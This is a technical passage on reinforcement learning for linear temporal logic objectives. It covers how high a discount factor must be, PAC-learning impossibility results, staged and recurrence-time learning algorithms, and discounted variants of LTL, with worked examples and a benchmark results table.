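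For 100 states and rewards of 0 and 1, the bound on 1/ρ is 666,600, so γ = 0.9999985 is almost exactly at the limit, and 0.999999 is safely above it. Actual thresholds can be much lower. The earlier example, with two deterministic 20-step chains and about 40 states, required γ above 0.966, while the bound gives about 0.99998.

By contrast, the gap ρ between one and the Blackwell discount factor of a deterministic environment can shrink faster than the inverse of any polynomial in the number of states S. Allamigeon and colleagues construct examples in which 1/ρ exceeds exp(c(S log S)^(1/3)) for some constant c > 0. For rewards of a fixed size, the best known upper bound on 1/ρ is of order exp(c√S log S), with a different constant, so the rate of growth is still unknown. An LTL task with a correct reward avoids this difficulty because it only requires a policy with the highest average reward.

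### Random transitions can make the threshold exponential

Focusing on average reward helps less when transitions are random. For this case, Allamigeon and colleagues give the first mean-payoff bound in terms of S, M and W that allows a policy to have several recurrent classes. LTL tasks need this because a policy that may end in either an accepting loop or a trap has at least two such classes. The bound still contains the factor M^(S−1), so it grows exponentially with the number of states.

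Some exponential growth is unavoidable. In an example from the same paper, with the signs changed so that the agent maximises reward, the agent can either rest for a reward of 0 or take a reward of −1 to try to reach a prize state. An attempt succeeds only if S − 1 fair coin flips in a row come up heads. The first tails sends the agent back to the start, where each new attempt again gives a reward of −1. Once the agent reaches the prize state, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step.

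The agent needs 2^(S−1) attempts on average, and reaching the prize is worth about 1/(1 − γ), so trying is worthwhile only if 1/(1 − γ) is greater than about 2^(S−1). With 21 states, 2^(S−1) is about a million. If each coin comes up heads with probability 1/M and each attempt lowers the return by 2W − 1, then 1/(1 − γ) must be greater than about (2W − 1)M^(S−1), which has the same factor M^(S−1) as the upper bound.

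Allamigeon and colleagues present this example as a limit on the Blackwell discount factor, but it applies equally to the mean-payoff threshold. An agent that keeps trying has an average reward of 1, and one that rests has an average reward of 0, so if γ is too low, the discount-optimal policy also fails to maximize average reward. Allamigeon and colleagues also report a 2013 result by Boros and colleagues that the mean-payoff threshold can come exponentially close to one even if just a single state has random transitions.

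A discount factor this close to one is less of a problem for exact calculation than for learning. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that the number of digits needed to write their value of γ grows only polynomially with the size of the MDP, so linear programming can find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time. They also extend their bound to some cases in which the designer knows only a range for each transition probability and wants the best worst-case return.

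Learning from samples takes much more work. Allamigeon and colleagues cite model-free methods whose complexity grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ)³. In the four-state example, this factor is about 8,000 at γ = 0.95 and 6 × 10¹³ at γ = 0.999975, although both values lead to the right policy. A designer who knows the environment has little reason to do this extra work, because a model checker can compute the best satisfaction probability directly.

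### With the right reward, only delay matters

For LTL tasks in a known environment, a direct calculation gives a much more useful threshold than the general bounds. Suppose the agent learns from the reward machine that gives a reward of 1 per step for committing to one accepting loop. Once the agent is in such a loop, no other behaviour gives a higher return, so a discount-optimal policy stays there. The agent's return is γ^T/(1 − γ) if it first reaches the loop after T steps, and 0 if it never does.

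Multiplied by 1 − γ, the value of a discount-optimal policy is the average of γ^T, where T is the number of steps a run takes to reach a loop and runs that never reach one count as 0. This average is at most the policy's satisfaction probability. Let P be the highest satisfaction probability of any policy. Take a policy that achieves P, and let m be the average number of steps its successful runs take to reach a loop. If this policy then stays in the loop, its scaled value is at least Pγ^m. The discount-optimal policy's scaled value is at least as high, so its satisfaction probability is also at least Pγ^m.

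The loss in satisfaction probability is therefore at most m(1 − γ). If m is 100, γ = 0.999 limits the loss to 0.1, and the agent finds the best policy if it is ahead of every other by at least 0.1. The estimate for the two-discount scheme required γ = 0.9999975 for the same gap, with m′ = 100 and n = 10. The machine allows a lower γ because, of the three earlier problems, only delay remains. In the four-state example, m = 2 and d = 0.1, so the calculation gives γ = 0.95, close to the exact value of 0.9.

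Above the threshold, the agent also keeps a preference for speed, which eventual discounting lacks, without giving up any satisfaction probability.

The threshold can still be very close to one, because m can grow exponentially with the number of states. Suppose the earlier chain of eleven states, which takes 2,046 steps on average to cross, ends in an accepting loop, and the alternative is an immediate 60 percent chance of entering such a loop. The agent then chooses the chain only when γ is above about 0.9997. A chain of 21 states takes about two million steps on average, so 1 − γ must be below about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

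### No threshold repairs a wrong reward

When γ is above any of these thresholds, the agent maximises its average reward. If that average ranks policies incorrectly, a γ above the threshold guarantees the wrong choice. In the frequency example with a reward of 1 per accepting visit and α = 0.6, the Blackwell discount factor is 2/3, and the agent wrongly takes action B at every γ above it. With the reward machine, the agent takes action A at every γ between 0 and 1.

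## Learning when the required discount factor is unknown

A designer who knows the environment can calculate a sufficient discount factor, but a learning agent needs one before it knows the transition probabilities, and no single value is sufficient for all of them. In the delay example, the threshold p^(1/10) approaches one as p approaches one.

In this example, the agent errs only when p exceeds γ^10, so it loses at most 1 − γ^10 in satisfaction probability, which is 0.096 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0001 at γ = 0.99999. The loss is small because the detour always takes ten steps. If the detour's length is also unknown, the agent can lose almost all of the satisfaction probability.

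### No discounted reward works in every environment

Alur and colleagues prove this with a task of reaching a goal. A quick action leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. A patient action leads to a waiting room, from which the agent moves on to the goal with probability q at each step. For any q above zero, the patient action reaches the goal with probability one, though it takes 1/q steps on average to leave the waiting room. If the agent earns 1 at every step at the goal, the values, apart from a common factor, are

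quick: p  patient: γq/(1 − γ(1 − q))

With γ = 0.99 and q = 0.001, the patient action has a value of 0.09, so the agent gives up certain success for any chance of success above 9 percent. Increasing γ to 0.99999 raises the patient action's value to 0.99. But with the same γ, if q is one in ten million, the value falls below 0.01.

The theorem covers every discounted reward, including rewards that depend on the whole history. Suppose a designer knows the states, actions and labels but not the transition probabilities. For any γ below one and any reward machine the designer picks, there are transition probabilities under which a policy that maximises the discounted return does not maximise the probability of reaching the goal.

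The proof starts with p = 1 and q = 0. The quick action then always succeeds and the patient action never does, so the reward must give the quick action a higher return, by some margin g. Discounting makes distant rewards negligible, so after some number of steps t, rewards can change the return by at most g/2. If q is then raised so slightly that the agent still almost certainly stays in the waiting room for t steps, the patient action's return rises by at most a little more than g/2, and the quick action stays ahead. If p is also lowered by a small enough amount, the quick action still has the higher return, even though the patient action now succeeds with probability one and the quick action does not. Alur and colleagues note that a similar proof works for "never enter an unsafe state".

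This proof does not apply to eventual discounting, which does not discount time spent in the waiting room and so ranks the two actions correctly for every γ_B. But it can misrank the failing loop, whose value tends to 1 as ε tends to zero. For any γ_B chosen in advance, some failing loop therefore ranks above a policy that succeeds 99 percent of the time.

### Why more data does not settle the matter

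An agent might learn the transition probabilities first and then choose γ. Researchers test whether this can work with the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The user picks a tolerance η and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, a PAC algorithm must find a policy whose value is within η of the best. The number of samples it needs may depend on η, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities.

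PAC algorithms exist for discounted return with a fixed γ. They work because a small error in the estimated probabilities has only a small effect over roughly the first 1/(1 − γ) steps, and later steps carry little weight. Satisfaction probability lacks this property, as Alur and colleagues show with an example adapted from Littman and colleagues. In the example, the agent must never enter an unsafe state. Action a keeps the agent where it is, and action b leads to an unsafe state. The best policy takes action a forever and always succeeds.

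If each probability changes by one in a million, action a leads to an unsafe state with that probability at every step, and action b leads with that probability to a state where the agent stays safe forever. Taking a forever then fails with probability one, so the best policy takes b immediately and succeeds one time in a million. In the original environment, that policy always fails. An agent whose estimates are off by only one in a million can therefore choose the worst possible policy.

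This example also shows a limit on modifying the environment, for instance by adding random exits. Alur and colleagues call a translation *robust* if every policy that is close enough to optimal for the new objective is also nearly optimal for the original task. They prove that no robust translation turns safety tasks into discounted rewards if it doesn't depend on the transition probabilities and takes at most one real step per step of the modified environment. Such a translation would turn the two environments above into almost identical discounted problems, so the best policy for one would be nearly optimal for the other. Robustness would then make that policy nearly optimal for both original tasks, which is impossible.

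### The impossibility of PAC learning for LTL

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin use two environments to explain the difficulty. In both, the agent starts in a state g and must eventually reach a state h. From g, one action leads to h with probability q, the other leads to a trap with probability q, and otherwise the agent stays in g. The environments differ only in which action can lead to h and which can lead to the trap.

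Always taking the right action succeeds with probability one. But until the agent has left g at least once, it cannot tell which environment it is in. For any policy, the satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to one, so the policy can be within η of the best in at most one of them if η is below 1/2. An agent that has never seen an exit therefore fails at least half the time in one of the environments. After N samples, it has seen no exit with probability at least (1 − q)^N, so a PAC guarantee requires (1 − q)^N/2 ≤ δ, or

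N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − q).

For δ = 0.1, this bound is about 1,600 samples if q = 0.001 and 1.6 million if q = 0.000001. No fixed number of samples is enough for every q. The bound applies even if the agent can sample any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every LTL formula that is not *finitary*. A formula is finitary if a fixed number of initial steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it, as in "stay in yellow for the next two steps". For every other formula, some pattern satisfies it if repeated forever, but the agent can still fail after any number of repetitions, or some pattern violates it if repeated forever, but the agent can still succeed after any number of repetitions. The patrol is an example of the first case, because the robot can enter the blue room after any number of laps. Placing the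 repeating pattern in g and the two possible continuations after it gives the same pair of environments. Finitary formulas allow PAC learning, because they reduce to collecting rewards over a fixed number of steps.

Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for safety and reachability. It also applies to limit-average reward, which can express safety.

Yang and colleagues tested several learning algorithms on the two-environment example. For Q-learning with the two-discount scheme, they lowered q in stages from 0.1 to 0.001 and measured how many samples the agent needed to find a near-optimal policy 90 percent of the time. They describe the growth in the number of samples as exponential, but they divided q by the same factor at each stage, so growth proportional to 1/q, as in the lower bound, would also look exponential from one stage to the next.

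They conjecture that surrogates such as the two-discount scheme are PAC-learnable at fixed parameters. If so, the agent can reliably learn the best policy for a given γ and γ_B, but no finite amount of data guarantees that these values suit the task.

### Raising the discount factor in stages

If no fixed γ is safe, the agent can keep raising it. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*, use this idea together with their reward machine, which makes average reward agree with satisfaction probability. At stage k = 1, 2, 3, …, the agent runs a PAC algorithm for discounted reward with

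- discount factor γ_k = 1 − 1/k,
- tolerance 1/k, and
- failure probability 1/k².

If a policy's average reward is below the best by g, its discounted return at stage k falls short by about g/(1 − γ_k) = gk, apart from a bounded amount that it may gain early on. This shortfall grows with k while the tolerance shrinks, so from some stage on, every policy within the tolerance has the best average reward. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the PAC algorithm fails at only finitely many stages with probability one, and from some stage on every policy it returns is optimal.

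The argument requires a smallest gap g, which exists if the PAC algorithm returns deterministic policies, because there are finitely many of them. If the algorithm could return randomised policies, the one it returns at stage k might enter a trap with probability 1/k². These policies could all stay within the tolerance without any of them being exactly optimal, though their satisfaction probabilities would still converge to the best one. Palasamudram and colleagues say that Le and colleagues prove only this weaker kind of convergence, but Le and colleagues state in their theorem that the policies are exactly optimal from some stage on.

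The schedule requires no knowledge of the environment and was the first method proven to converge for every LTL task. It resolved another question that Alur and colleagues had left open.

The method's weakness is that the user cannot tell when it has converged. In the delay example with p = 0.9, the agent should take the risky route up to stage 95 and the certain route from stage 96 on. A user who stopped after 90 stages would have seen the agent settle on the wrong route. With p = 0.999, the switch comes at about stage 10,000.

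A better stopping rule would not solve this. Suppose an algorithm stops in every environment, including a version of the two-environment example with q = 0, where the agent never leaves g. There it will usually stop within some number of steps N. If q is positive but far smaller than 1/N, the agent almost certainly sees the same thing in both environments, so it stops with the same policy in both, and that policy is wrong in at least one.

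Later stages also take more work. If the work per stage grows as 1/(1 − γ)³, stage 10,000 takes a million times as much as stage 100, even before counting the tighter tolerance. Le and colleagues suggest reusing the estimated transition probabilities from earlier stages, which would save some of this work.

### Assuming a recurrence time

A PAC guarantee becomes possible if the user knows something about how quickly the environment's long-run behaviour appears. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) measures this with the *recurrence time* T. For a fixed policy and a tolerance η, T is the smallest number of steps within which a run visits every state of some recurrent class twice with probability at least 1 − η. For an MDP, T is the largest such value over all deterministic memoryless policies.

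When ε = 0.01, the agent in the failing loop needs about 300 steps to fall into the trap with 95 percent probability, so T is at least about 300 for η = 0.05. When ε = 0.001, T is at least about 3,000.

The algorithm of Perez and colleagues uses no discounting. It builds a model of the product MDP and treats an action in a state as known once the agent has tried it there often enough. In the model, unknown actions lead straight to permanent success. The agent computes the best policy in this optimistic model, follows it for T steps, updates the model and repeats. Because the model is optimistic, the agent tries unknown actions that might help. The algorithm stops when the agent's policy can reach only known states and actions within T steps.

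With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's satisfaction probability is within 6η of the best. The number of steps on which the agent follows a policy more than 9η worse than the best grows at most as S³AT³/η⁴, up to logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

Unlike the staged schedule, this algorithm stops with a guarantee, but the guarantee depends on T. If the user sets T too low, the agent can stop early with a bad policy and no warning.

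A user who knows only the smallest positive transition probability p_min can bound T by

T ≤ 2S · log(η/2)/log(1 − p_min^S),

but this bound can be uselessly large. In one experiment, an agent on a small grid had to visit two cells again and again without entering a trap. The product had 12 states and T was 19. With p_min = 0.2 and η = 0.05, the bound is about 20 billion.

Even with the true T, the formula requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state of that grid, with δ = 0.1, to guarantee a policy within 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes, and Perez and colleagues never saw it return a suboptimal policy. In a second experiment, on a chain of eight states, far fewer samples than the theory requires were usually enough. They conclude that the bounds could be tightened.

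### Guessing the smallest probability

Palasamudram and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their algorithm also runs in stages, but it guesses a lower bound on the environment's positive transition probabilities instead of a discount factor. At stage k, it sets this bound, the tolerance and the failure probability to 2^−k. The task is to reach a target set, and the algorithm uses no rewards.

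The agent uses repeated simulations to compute a cautious estimate of each transition probability, which is the observed frequency minus a margin of error. It then calculates a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching the target. The lower bound counts the probability left over by the cautious estimates as failure, and the upper bound counts it as success. Before calculating the bounds, the agent merges each end component into a single state, because otherwise the bounds could stay at 0 and 1 forever. The guess about p_min determines how often the agent must try each action before concluding that a set of states has no further exits and merging them.

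Once 2^−k is below p_min, each stage gives a valid PAC guarantee. Once 2^−k is also below the smallest gap between the best policy and the next best, a policy within the tolerance must be optimal. If p_min is 0.01 and the gap is 0.1, both conditions hold from stage 7. The failure probabilities again have a finite sum, so only finitely many stages fail.

This algorithm has an advantage over raising γ because its decisive stage depends on quantities with a clear meaning in the environment. But the user doesn't know these quantities, so this algorithm cannot certify its result either. The decisive stage can also be very late if the user relies on the general separation bound for the gap. For the earlier case with 10 states, the improved bound of 10⁻²⁶ gives stage 87.

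The theory requires more simulations than anyone could run, because the proof assumes only that one simulation reaches the least likely transition with probability at least (μp_k/A)^S, where μ is the share of random actions and p_k = 2^−k. With S = 10 states, A = 2 actions and μ = 0.1, this bound is about 10⁻³⁴ at stage k = 7. In their experiments, Palasamudram and colleagues instead let the number of simulations grow with k² and in proportion to the number of states discovered.

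They ran this version ten times on each of nine standard benchmarks, including communication protocols and a Pacman game. The table shows the best achievable probability of reaching the target, the probability under the learned policy, and how much learning the policy took to settle.

| Benchmark | States | States seen | Best probability | Learned policy | Stages | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
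| Consensus 2 | 272 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 397,467 |
| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 93.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569,282,328 |
| Firewire Abst | 623 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 3,377,329 |
| IJ 3 | 7 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
| IJ 10 | 1,023 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 822,547 |
| Pacman | 498 | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
| Philosophers MDP 3 | 956 | 46.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 3.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |
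| Zeroconf | 670 | 14.2% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 11,732 |

The agent found good policies early, often without exploring most of the environment. In Rabin 3, it saw fewer than 4 percent of the states. We learn little from Zeroconf, because the best probability rounds to zero and even a poor policy would match it. The experiments used far fewer simulations than the theorem requires, so they support the practical version but don't test the guarantee.

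In the dining philosophers benchmark, the agent settled on a good policy at stage 2. It could not confirm that the policy was good until much later, because the upper and lower bounds began to converge only around stage 16.

All nine tasks consist of reaching a target. Palasamudram and colleagues argue that LTL tasks reduce to this case, but the two reductions reintroduce some of the difficulty. The first uses the set of states from which the agent can succeed with probability one, which depends on the unknown transition graph. The second uses random exits, which again require a suitable γ_B.

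### Making time part of the task

Designers can also change the specification so that discounting becomes part of its meaning. In geometric LTL (GLTL), which Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, each temporal operator has a time limit drawn from a geometric distribution. If an operator expires with probability 1 − γ at each step, "eventually reach the goal" means reaching it before the operator expires. An agent that arrives at step k succeeds with probability γ^k. "Always stay safe" means staying safe until the operator expires, so an agent that first enters an unsafe state at step k succeeds with probability 1 − γ^k.

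These two formulas reduce directly to discounted reward. For "eventually", the agent receives a reward of 1 when it first reaches the goal. For "always", it receives a penalty of 1 at its first violation, and the formula's value is 1 minus the expected discounted penalty.

The change removes the sensitivity to tiny probabilities. Action a keeps the agent safe except for a one-in-a-million chance of a slip at each step. That chance lowers the value of taking a forever from 1 to 0 under LTL, but only to about 0.9999 under GLTL with γ = 0.99. An agent can learn the GLTL value from finite data because events that are very unlikely to happen before the operator expires barely affect it.

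*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies discounted LTL, which gives each run a score between 0 and 1 instead of a random time limit. For the two formulas above, the scores are again γ^k and 1 − γ^k. When all operators share one discount factor, a reward machine reduces every formula in the logic to discounted reward.

The two logics matter most for nested formulas such as "always eventually p". In discounted LTL, the score of "always φ" is the smallest value of 1 − γ^i(1 − x_i) over all steps i, where x_i is the score of φ from step i on. For "always eventually p", this depends on the worst early gap between visits to p, not on the number of visits. In the frequency example with γ = 0.99, action A scores 0.99 and action B scores 0.6, so the agent chooses correctly. But a loop that visits p once every 1,000 steps scores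 about 0.01, so the agent would choose almost any faster alternative over it.

As Perez and colleagues point out, discounted logics have a significantly different meaning from LTL. In the delay example, the agent still takes the risky route whenever p exceeds γ^10. A robot that enters a forbidden stairwell after 500 steps scores 0.993 on "never enter the stairwell" at γ = 0.99. This is acceptable if the designer cares less about later failures, for example because the robot will be out of service by then. The designer can then choose γ from the robot's expected lifetime, without knowing the transition probabilities. If a late failure is as bad as an early one, the discounted formula describes the wrong task.

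### The cost of a high discount factor

Choosing an extremely high γ to keep the original LTL task makes learning slow, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the agent estimates every transition probability to within α. By a lemma of Perez and colleagues, the resulting error in the probability of reaching a given state within H steps is at most αSH. Under discounting, roughly the first H = 1/(1 − γ) steps matter, so keeping the error within η requires α to be about η/(SH).

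By Hoeffding's inequality, the agent then needs on the order of (SH/η)² samples of each action in each state. If collecting one useful sample takes an episode of H steps, the total number of steps grows as H³, or 1/(1 − γ)³. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.99999 therefore multiplies this estimate by a billion. The growth is the same as for the model-free methods in the previous section and matches the factor T³ in the bound of Perez and colleagues.

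The estimate gives a sufficient number of samples, but fewer may be enough. If the outcome of the task depends on a rare transition of probability q, H must be of order 1/q, so the estimate grows as 1/q³. The lower bound of Yang and colleagues grows only as 1/q. Better algorithms might close some of this gap, but any algorithm must still wait for the rare transition to occur.

### What finite episodes can show

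Episodes of finite length can be used to estimate a policy's satisfaction probability if they are long enough. Perez and colleagues describe a simple way to do this for a fixed policy. The user simulates runs of length T, builds a graph of each run's transitions, and checks whether the run ended in a recurrent class of that graph that satisfies the task. After log(2/δ)/(2η²) runs, the share that pass is within 2η of the true satisfaction probability, with confidence 1 − δ. For η = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, about 600 runs are enough.

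Running more episodes does not help if each episode is too short. With 50-step episodes, the failing loop with ε = 0.01 usually looks like a recurrent class, so the estimate converges to about 0.6 instead of zero.

Long episodes without a failure support claims about a limited future. If an agent completes 100,000 steps in a loop without failing, its failure probability per step is unlikely to be above 0.00003, because a higher one would have given it less than a 5 percent chance of getting that far. At or below that rate, it would complete another 1,000 steps with probability at least 0.97. But the data cannot distinguish a failure rate of zero from a rate of one in a billion, and only a rate of zero satisfies "always".

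If the learner knows that p_min is 0.01, however, about 460 safe tries of an action in a state are enough to rule out a trap there with 99 percent confidence, as calculated earlier. This holds for the infinite future as well as for the next 1,000 steps.
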